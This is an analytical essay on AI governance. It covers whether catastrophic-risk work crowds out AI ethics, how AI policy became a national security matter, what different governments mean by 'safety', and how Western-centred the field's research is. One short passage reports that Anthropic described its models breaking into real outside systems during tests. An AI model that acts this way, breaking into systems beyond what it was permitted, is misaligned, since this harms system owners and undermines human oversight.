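| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Such an even split between safety and ethics papers would be surprising if safety had crowded ethics out of these conferences. The choice of conferences may slightly inflate the ethics count, because it includes two of that field's main meetings. The counts also can't show how many ethics papers there would have been if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

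The two groups don't work together much. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been roughly half. But 51% of these authors used keywords from both lists, so sorting collaborations into two sides probably exaggerates how separate the groups are.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, which suggests that a few prolific authors connect most of the network whatever their field. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author could be linked in five steps, compared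 with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

The fact that two groups of researchers rarely write papers together does not show that they compete. Cardiologists and dermatologists rarely do either, and they don't compete for patients. The study covered mostly technical conferences, not governance institutes, and it contains no data on grants.

The AlgorithmWatch paper cites $336 million that Coefficient had directed to safety research, a figure from a 2023 forum post, but gives no matching figure for ethics. Even a large gap between safety and ethics funding wouldn't show crowding out, because Coefficient's main alternatives to AI safety are global health and other catastrophic risks. Money it withdrew from AI safety would probably go to those causes rather than to work on AI's present harms, such as audits of welfare software.

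Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms are more likely to compete for money within company and government budgets, since a ministry with a fixed sum for AI research has to divide it. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson described may be an example. Technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, though, so those teams might have shrunk anyway.

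### What did legislators write about?

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those mentions came with detailed measures rather than a few sentences. The collection includes bills that never passed, so it shows what federal officials and lawmakers paid attention to more than what they achieved.

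The documents covered security, robustness and governance much more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. They rarely discussed environmental damage or the devaluation of human work, and seldom in detail. On its face this supports the critics, but the documents also rarely discussed the risks of many AI systems interacting with one another, which is a worry about the future.

The wider dataset behind the study, which covers other countries too, shows the same mixture. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group that classified it, lists these among the risks that appear most and least often:

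| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | The welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Systems that are unreliable or not capable enough | Interactions between many AI systems |
| Loss of privacy | Economic and cultural devaluation of human work |
| Lack of transparency | Centralisation of power |
| | Environmental harm |

Loss of privacy is a present harm that AI ethics often discusses, while the welfare of AI systems is among its most speculative topics. The pattern looks more like technical faults crowding out social ones than like the future crowding out the present. Legislators seem to find it easier to write about a model that leaks data than about one that makes a few firms too powerful. This fits Lazar and Nelson's complaint better than it fits the simple version of the distraction argument.

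An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the classifying. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* first compared five models with human reviewers in a trial on six documents. "Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misunderstood that category, so the table omits it.

Hung and colleagues also compared the federal documents with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents about each risk that mentioned the sector. For example, a sector rated 0.75 and mentioned in a fifth of the documents would have a gap of 0.55. Almost every gap is positive because no sector appears in every document, so only the ranking means much. Relative to the experts' ratings, finance and healthcare got little attention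 and national security got a lot.

AI ethics researchers worry about biased lending and faulty medical software, so this gives them some support. However, the collection mostly leaves out general laws. A ban on discrimination in lending applies to a bank's algorithm whether or not the ban mentions AI, while few older laws cover autonomous systems escaping control. Counting only AI documents will make present harms look more neglected than they are.

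Experts' lists of risks were also more balanced than the federal documents. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported in 2024 that 71% of published frameworks for classifying AI risks included discrimination and toxic content, and 76% included failures of the systems themselves.

Individual laws and orders often address both catastrophic risks and present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that President Biden's order dealt with bias and fraud as well as extreme risks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that the European Commission's president repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, and that a year later the Commission had Yoshua Bengio chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The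 EU's AI Act also restricts facial recognition, a long-standing concern of AI ethics.

California is the best case for checking directly whether the two concerns compete. In 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues note that he objected partly because the bill did not cover smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage. The following year he signed a narrower law on frontier models and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots. California could evidently legislate on both subjects, although legislators might have passed more bills on discrimination if SB 1047 had taken up less of their time. Comparing the committee hours spent on each subject before and after 2023 would be a better test.

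### Who gets the blame?

Stephen Casper, himself an AI safety researcher, thinks the usual technical framing of AI safety is too easy on companies. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he observes that the leading companies admit catastrophe is possible but present it mainly as a problem of technical alignment. Their proposed solution would also leave them with trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

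Loi and colleagues add that extinction is an unusually comfortable risk for a company to discuss, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. A lawsuit over a chatbot that manipulated a customer threatens the business much more immediately. Grand language about AI can also hide ordinary commercial aims. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

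These arguments show that companies could benefit from talking about extinction, but not that this is why they do it. Swoboda and colleagues think using such talk as a strategy would be risky, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to focus on future dangers would have less reason to stop such warnings.

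Talk of catastrophe needn't hide responsibility either. SB 1047 placed duties on a specific group, the developers of the largest models. Its weakness was that it had little bearing on hospitals or employers that use smaller models badly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Victor Zhenyi Wang, 2024) contrasts the bill with the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which "safe" meant that a system had passed independent audits and did not discriminate. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, when she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

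### Must one concern displace the other?

Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to test each step. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper isn't neutral. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
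3. It lets companies steer discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The argument also needs a second premise, that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and, if so, whether it would be a distraction. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. AI executives do have a lot of influence, as did executives in tobacco and energy, who usually played risks down. The paper concludes that the argument is largely unsupported.

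The paper seems right about the causes, but its evidence on distraction is thinner. Its examples show that politicians and companies still dealt with some present harms, but not that they dealt with as many as they would have without the concern about catastrophe. In one example, Google withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, but those pictures embarrassed the company publicly, which a biased credit score usually doesn't do. The paper also concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, could reduce discrimination without doing anything to prevent extinction.

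The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asks why people shouldn't worry about both catastrophe and present harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticises an editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability, but this doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget.

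Present harms may also add to the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that systems already in use could make other existential risks worse through their effects on society and politics. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar chain, in which rights violations weaken democracy, and weak democracies then fail to cooperate against larger threats. Anyone who finds this plausible has a reason to care about present harms, even if extinction is their only concern. Neither paper quantifies the effect, so it is hard to say how much it matters.

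Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, question whether safety research is mostly about catastrophe. Their literature review found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as vulnerability to malicious inputs. They worry that equating safety with existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and turns people who doubt predictions of catastrophe against useful safeguards. An AI ethics researcher could reply that a robust system may still be unjust, since a fraud detector that nobody can trick might still accuse innocent families.

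Catastrophic risk is sometimes neglected too. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI with insults instead of arguments, and brush aside real advances by calling language models things like "spicy autocorrect". By Roytburg and Miller's account, the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't deal with long-term catastrophe. If safety researchers are right about the risk, ignoring it would be a far worse mistake than overfunding it, but if they are wrong, overfunding it will have diverted help from people who are losing jobs or benefits to faulty software now.

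### Measures that both sides support

Like independent audits, the proposals in several open letters listed by Bristow and colleagues drew support from both sides. One letter asked the EU to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, and another called for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent. A third asked for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to sue or ban outsiders who test their models in good faith. That protection would help someone looking for racial bias as much as someone checking whether a model gives useful advice on making a bioweapon.

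Safety researchers have also tried to work with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford brought the two groups together at a workshop in November 2023, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* found significant overlap in the groups' goals. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, in which a model would have to both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups of people fairly. They suggest that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could help auditors find discrimination.

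Even the fiercest critics sometimes favour the same policies as the people they criticise. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Some of the people most worried about extinction want the same thing, and it goes further than most governance institutes do.

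## Did the field help turn AI policy into a national security matter?

American officials now often discuss AI as a contest with China, and some critics think the AI governance field encouraged them to. If they are right, the field shares responsibility for the consequences. Governments tend to make security policy in secret and with less patience for civil rights objections.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

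Political scientists call the process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* to explain why people treat some dangers as emergencies and tolerate others. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, but only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and go to war.

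In this theory, an issue can start outside politics, become a subject of ordinary debate and lawmaking, and then move beyond the ordinary rules. For the last step, someone with authority has to declare that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. This declaration, called a "securitizing move", succeeds only if the relevant audience, which may be the public or a small group of officials, accepts both the threat and the exceptional measures.

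The American controls on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, can illustrate each part.

| Part of the theory | Chip export controls |
|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | Officials such as President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who said that September that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies |
| What they say is threatened | American national security |
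| The threat | China's armed forces using advanced AI and supercomputers |
| The audience | Congress, and the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines |
| Exceptional measures | A licence requirement that blocked most sales of the best AI chips, and took effect while the government was still collecting public comments |

The fit isn't perfect, because the Commerce Department used an existing export control law and so stretched the normal rules more than it broke them. The audience's belief in the threat also wavered. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker AI chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to national survival.

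Calling an issue securitized doesn't settle whether it should have been treated as a security matter. Securitization theory's founders generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, but some of their critics think climate change, for example, is dangerous enough to justify emergency action.

### A think tank for the security world

The field's closest link to the security establishment is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and later became head of RAND. Other early staff came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and the director of strategy came from Open Philanthropy.

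Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* said the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would analyse what emerging technologies mean for national security. Within three years, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former employees were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. By then, Open Philanthropy had agreed to raise CSET's total funding to more than $100 million.

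Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant don't fit the accusation well. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it complained that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and warned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped that better advice would make officials more careful. Its list of the grant's risks includes premature regulation, but not the possibility that a well-funded think tank full of former security officials might strengthen the focus on superiority it was supposed to correct.

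CSET's influence is easiest to see in chip policy. Its researchers mapped the supply chain and recommended that America and its allies jointly restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. One of them, Saif Khan, later worked on technology at the National Security Council. But when CSET was getting started, the first Trump administration was already pressing the Dutch government to block a sale of the most advanced chipmaking machine to China. CSET probably helped officials target controls better, but many of them wanted controls anyway.

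### Threats and risks

Governments can also treat AI as dangerous without naming an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threat language from risk language in discussions of AI and security. People using threat language name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures, while those using risk language describe harm that might happen and call for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins.

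They collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and labelled passages by theme using 30 codes. Two of the official documents came out very differently:

| Share of all labels in the document | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's document. They suggest that an institution's job shapes its language, so a security commission will write about adversaries and a White House policy office will write about risks to manage. They considered whether differences between the Trump and Biden administrations explained the contrast instead, but had too few texts to tell.

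People with ties to the field worked on both documents. Matheny was a member of the commission while he ran CSET, and after he took over RAND, its staff supplied drafts for the order. This supports the idea that the institution matters more than the adviser, but it also makes it hard to say that the field as a whole pushed in one direction.

The study's percentages describe the texts its authors chose, not American policy in general. The authors also work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research and has an interest in how governments handle such risks.

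### When humanity is the thing to protect

The scientists and technical groups in the sample mostly described AI as a danger to everyone. Examples include the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Dialogues' statements, however, call for international rules more than emergency powers.

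Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on a scale larger than a single state. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) explains that securitization usually happens between states or similar groups because they can easily present one another as threats. When the danger is to all humanity, there is no such obvious enemy, and it is harder to find an audience with the power to respond.

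Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why these attempts fail. *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a memorial post on the effective altruism forum, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation. He examined the 1940s effort to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears concluded that they fail to act together when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

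Sears thought three things decided which fear would win: how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups promoting each view were, and what leaders themselves believed. Three cases are limited evidence for an explanation with three factors, especially as the AI case is unfinished. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that efforts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change have failed so far, but they find the existing explanations unconvincing and look instead at how people think about time. We can be more confident that these efforts often fail than that Sears correctly explained why.

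Biological weapons are a partly encouraging case. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States ended its own weapons programme out of self-interest, because it did not want such weapons to spread to its adversaries, and countries negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. The decision made everyone safer, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept making the weapons.

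They think AI could follow the same path. If Washington made AI companies protect their models from Chinese spies, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. But a government that mainly feared losing a race might spend less time on testing, or even attack a rival's data centres to stop it from finishing a decisive system. The effect on the rest of the world therefore depends on whether officials are more afraid of AI itself or of China having it first.

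Protecting humanity can also be a dangerous goal. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would speak for humanity and worry that a "global security elite" would pass off its own interests as everyone's. One of their examples is Future of Humanity Institute founder Nick Bostrom's argument that some technologies might be dangerous enough to require worldwide surveillance. Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so this criticism also comes from inside the field.

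### Race talk

Researchers in the field warned about the language of competition before CSET existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that talk of a race could do damage even if nobody was racing, because it makes governments suspicious and discourages open discussion. They also argued that a real race would tempt developers to neglect safety, and that the winner might gain dangerous power over everyone else. They wanted leaders to present AI as a shared project instead.

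Leopold Aschenbrenner took nearly the opposite view in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had worked for the FTX Future Fund and then OpenAI, and he founded an AI investment firm, so he had money at stake in the boom he predicted. He expected AI to start automating AI research within a few years and to far surpass humans soon afterwards. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win," he wrote. He expected the government to end up running superintelligence development in something like the Manhattan Project.

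Aschenbrenner had a safety argument for racing. If America were only two months ahead at the critical moment, it could not stop to check whether its systems were under control without risking its lead. With a lead of one or two years, it could spend an extra six months on that work and still be first.

Critics in the AI safety community used Sears's theory against Aschenbrenner. By one count, his essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The critics doubted that a government would give up any of its lead for safety once it believed that survival depended on staying ahead. America kept building the atomic bomb after the German programme had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. They also objected that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words and then treated the race as inevitable.

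Some readers in the same community still preferred Aschenbrenner's plan. They saw little prospect of a pause or a deal with China, and thought Republican politicians might listen to security officials even if they dismissed AI safety as a left-wing cause. Their argument is a serious one, because the critics' alternative needs Washington and Beijing to agree. But the argument holds only if security officials become worried about AI itself. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a new Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, which suggests that at least some of them were more worried about falling behind China than about the technology. There is no public evidence on whether Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the recommendation.

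### Pressure from elsewhere

Governments and armed forces had started treating AI as a strategic technology well before most of the field's work. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Pentagon launched Project Maven the same year to analyse drone footage with AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and CSET opened a few months later to meet existing demand.

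AI companies then contributed by seeking defence work and by making the case for competition themselves. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, wrote a newspaper article about how America could keep its AI advantage over China.

AI companies also cite rivalry with China to argue against the rules the field proposes, as Wei and colleagues heard in their interviews. By autumn 2026, Pentagon leaders were publicly attacking effective altruism. The field may have helped officials see AI as a security issue, but it has had little control over what they did with the idea.

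Nobody has measured how much of the shift came from each source. The field's share was probably largest in chip controls, where officials needed technical knowledge that few people had. It was probably small in the military's adoption of AI, which began without the field and had plenty of support from contractors.

### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In its headline, Politico presented the renaming as Britain following Vance's lead.

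The new name probably changed the institute's work less than the headline suggests, since it had tested models for dangerous abilities from the start. Still, the government made a real choice about whose problems count when it dropped bias from the remit of its best-equipped AI testing body. That choice was easy because the institute's main purpose was to prevent catastrophe, so it could give up work on discrimination and carry on much as before. Critics can reasonably blame the field for part of that.

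The American change in June 2025 is harder to call securitization. The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre nevertheless kept testing for cyber and biological dangers, and gained the task of assessing AI systems made by foreign adversaries. In both countries, politicians kept the part of the safety agenda that resembled traditional security work.

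### Has "AI safety" weakened military safety?

The most serious accusation comes from AI Now, a research institute that works mainly on corporate power and present harms. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are replacing strict engineering standards with weaker ones, and that talk of an arms race gives them an excuse.

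Their argument starts with how engineers make a dangerous system safe. Before anyone can test a nuclear plant, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis, thought that experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave that decision to society. Engineers can then turn the decision into a numerical limit. At the strictest standard level, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Finally, the builder writes a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

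AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case", but Khlaaf and Myers West say they have changed its meaning. A company may claim that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe, giving an acceptable failure rate or naming the use. A good score on a general test, such as a set of puzzles, is also weak evidence that a model can identify military targets. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Israel's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

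This is a good criticism of the borrowed vocabulary. A defence official who reads "safety case" might well assume that a model has met a standard when nobody has applied one. The criticism is less convincing about what caused the problem. Khlaaf and Myers West argue from documents and examples, and do not identify a military standard that officials lowered because of safety research. Most of the safety frameworks they criticise come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, not governance institutes. Armies also want AI for speed and advantage, and would probably want it even if nobody had written about existential risk.

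The tests that AI safety researchers developed often address a different question, such as whether a chatbot could help someone make a bioweapon. For that kind of risk, engineers have no long record of failures from which to calculate an acceptable rate. But the military can measure errors in translation and target selection, so commanders should require a traditional safety case for those uses, however well the model does on general tests.

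### Do governments mean the same thing by "safety"?

If AI has become a security issue everywhere, countries might at least worry about the same danger. Guo and Zhang (2026) tested this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, using official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. For each place, they recorded which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window, then built a network linking the terms that were often paired.

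To find the words most closely tied to "safety", they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The result is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

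| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms with the most influential links | Conformity assessment, the bodies that certify products | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Words closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

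Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies products, the United States tries to make systems reliable, and China controls what AI services produce to protect social order. Guo and Zhang argue that this mismatch, more than rivalry or conflicting values, explains why international coordination fails.

The European result rests on plenty of text. "Health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety", partly because the EU's AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American result is much weaker. A word that occurs once falls within 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15. The claim that Americans think of safety as an engineering property therefore seems to depend on one mention of each word. The published counts also imply that the American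 texts came to only about 2,000 words after cleaning.

With that caution, the American network gives little support to the idea that security has come to dominate AI policy. Its five best-connected terms include rights and privacy, but not China or any military terms. But Guo and Zhang studied documents about governing AI, and a collection of export rules and Pentagon strategies would surely produce a different network.

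They also go too far in suggesting that governments with different ideas of safety can't coordinate. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they didn't need a common definition of AI safety to do so.

### When the threat is real

Some dangers that critics thought the field exaggerated now look like ordinary work for security agencies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said there was no immediate threat to the public.

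The companies had told the American government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery was valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). A think tank could have published a warning but could not have checked classified networks or told their operators what to do. Security agencies can also collect intelligence on foreign hackers and share secrets with allies.

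The same episode has the drawback that critics predicted. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so independent cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is, and the public has to take the findings largely on trust. Withholding the details is sensible while people are still replacing the vulnerable systems. A week earlier Anthropic had published separate results on another kind of cryptography, and a panel of outside experts was able to examine them and conclude that they did not break current American standards.

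Governments can often use security expertise without making AI policy an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the reporting duties in Biden's order resemble those that drug and aircraft makers already have. They think a system that registered and controlled every AI model above a certain ability would probably require securitization first. This distinction is useful, but politics can make it less clear. Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, because Congress had not passed a law for AI. Researchers who wanted a fairly ordinary safety rule ended up relying on a national security power.

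Relying on security powers also affects which harms receive attention. An intelligence agency has much more reason to investigate a model that can break encryption than one that wrongly refuses people loans. Chip controls may slow China's armed forces, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to distrust American safety proposals. Governments could reduce some of these problems by giving secret measures an expiry date, keeping scientific contacts with China open, and paying a civilian body to test for discrimination, with the same access to models as the security institutes.

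## Whose countries and perspectives does the field represent?

People almost everywhere use AI, but a few rich countries host most of the institutes that study how to govern it. Critics think this is unfair to the many people who will live under the resulting rules without having had a say in them. They also think it makes the research worse, because someone working in Oxford or Washington may overlook a problem that would be obvious in Lagos.

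### Where the research comes from

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Georgetown think tank CSET, counts English-language articles about AI safety. ETO's *AI safety* page gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country of at least one author | Share of all articles | Share of the most-cited articles | Growth in articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 66% |
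| China | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

These figures only partly support the complaint that Americans and Britons dominate. China comes second, and India has nearly as many articles as Britain, although far fewer of India's are among the most cited. The count is a rough measure of governance research because ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a very broad definition of AI safety and leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

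The same post gave a higher American share, 30% for 2018 to 2023. ETO's data or method must have changed between the two counts, so the difference probably isn't a real decline. The older count covered about 45,000 articles, and 30% of that is 13,500, which is more American articles than the newer count found for a later period.

For governance specifically, *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a review of academic papers, also puts the United States and China in the lead. The institutes that advise Western governments are less geographically spread out than the articles. GovAI is in Britain, CSET and RAND are in the United States, and the largest funders are American or European. It is harder to say where the grants go, because funders' totals rarely show where recipients work.

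AI policies come from a similar set of places. New America, an American think tank, and Brazil's Igarapé Institute reviewed nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, according to *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024). Latin America and Africa, which have about a quarter of the world's people, produced 7%.

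The related field of global governance, which includes subjects such as climate and finance, has the same problem. Roger, Jordana and colleagues (2022), in *Global Governance Research*, examined 5,012 articles in that field, and less than 14% had a first author based in the Global South. The study counted every country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as part of the South, so the figure includes authors based in China but not those based in Mexico.

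Counting people by affiliation can also mislead. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) criticises Western dominance of AI rules. It uses "Global Majority" to mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Okolo runs an organisation in Washington, and Raji, a Nigerian lawyer, is a doctoral student in Illinois, so a count by affiliation would record their chapter as American.

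### Which governments take part

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined. These included the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
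| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The finding that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives is less damning than it sounds, because one initiative was a statement by the G7's ministers, which ruled out a full count for any other country. The sample also left out regional agreements and everything the UN had done itself, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. These omissions helped the advisory body's argument for a bigger UN role. The count of 118 countries that had joined none is more reliable, because a country needed to join only one initiative to be left out of it.

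Safety institutes show a similar pattern. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024. Kenya was the only one from Africa, and none came from Latin America. Brazil and China have since set up their own institutes.

### The critics' conferences look much the same

Many critics of the AI governance field come from AI ethics, and their research has a similar bias towards Western countries. In *WEIRD FAccTs* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) studied papers from 2018 to 2022 at the leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI. Of the 128 papers that used data about people whose countries they could identify, 84% covered only people from Western countries and 63% covered only people from the United States.

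This measures the people studied rather than the researchers. Convenience may be part of the explanation. An old American dataset on incomes appeared in 23 of the papers, and one on American criminal defendants appeared in 21. Researchers who collected their own data used slightly fewer Western participants, but the difference could be due to chance.

Authorship is also uneven across countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found American authors on 389 papers about AI bias, compared with 79 for Britain, 60 for China and 25 for India. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that most first authors in fairness research were in the Global North, as were most of the countries they wrote about. Because this research already concerns present harms, moving money to such work from catastrophic risk would not by itself bring in many more people from the Global South.

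### What researchers in rich countries may miss

A skewed list of authors matters more if it affects the content of the research. For example, designers often assume that each phone has one user and that a screen lock therefore protects the owner's privacy. Septiandri and colleagues cite research on India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where it may be socially unacceptable for a woman to refuse to hand over her phone. A lock then does little to protect her privacy, but a private browsing mode might help.

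Governments can also differ over what counts as a risk. LaForge says that countries with advanced AI industries mainly fear misuse, such as weapons, disinformation or loss of control. Developing countries worry more about "missed use", the loss of benefits in farming, health and education. A rule that delays a tool for spotting crop disease does harm that people who have never depended on a harvest may overlook.

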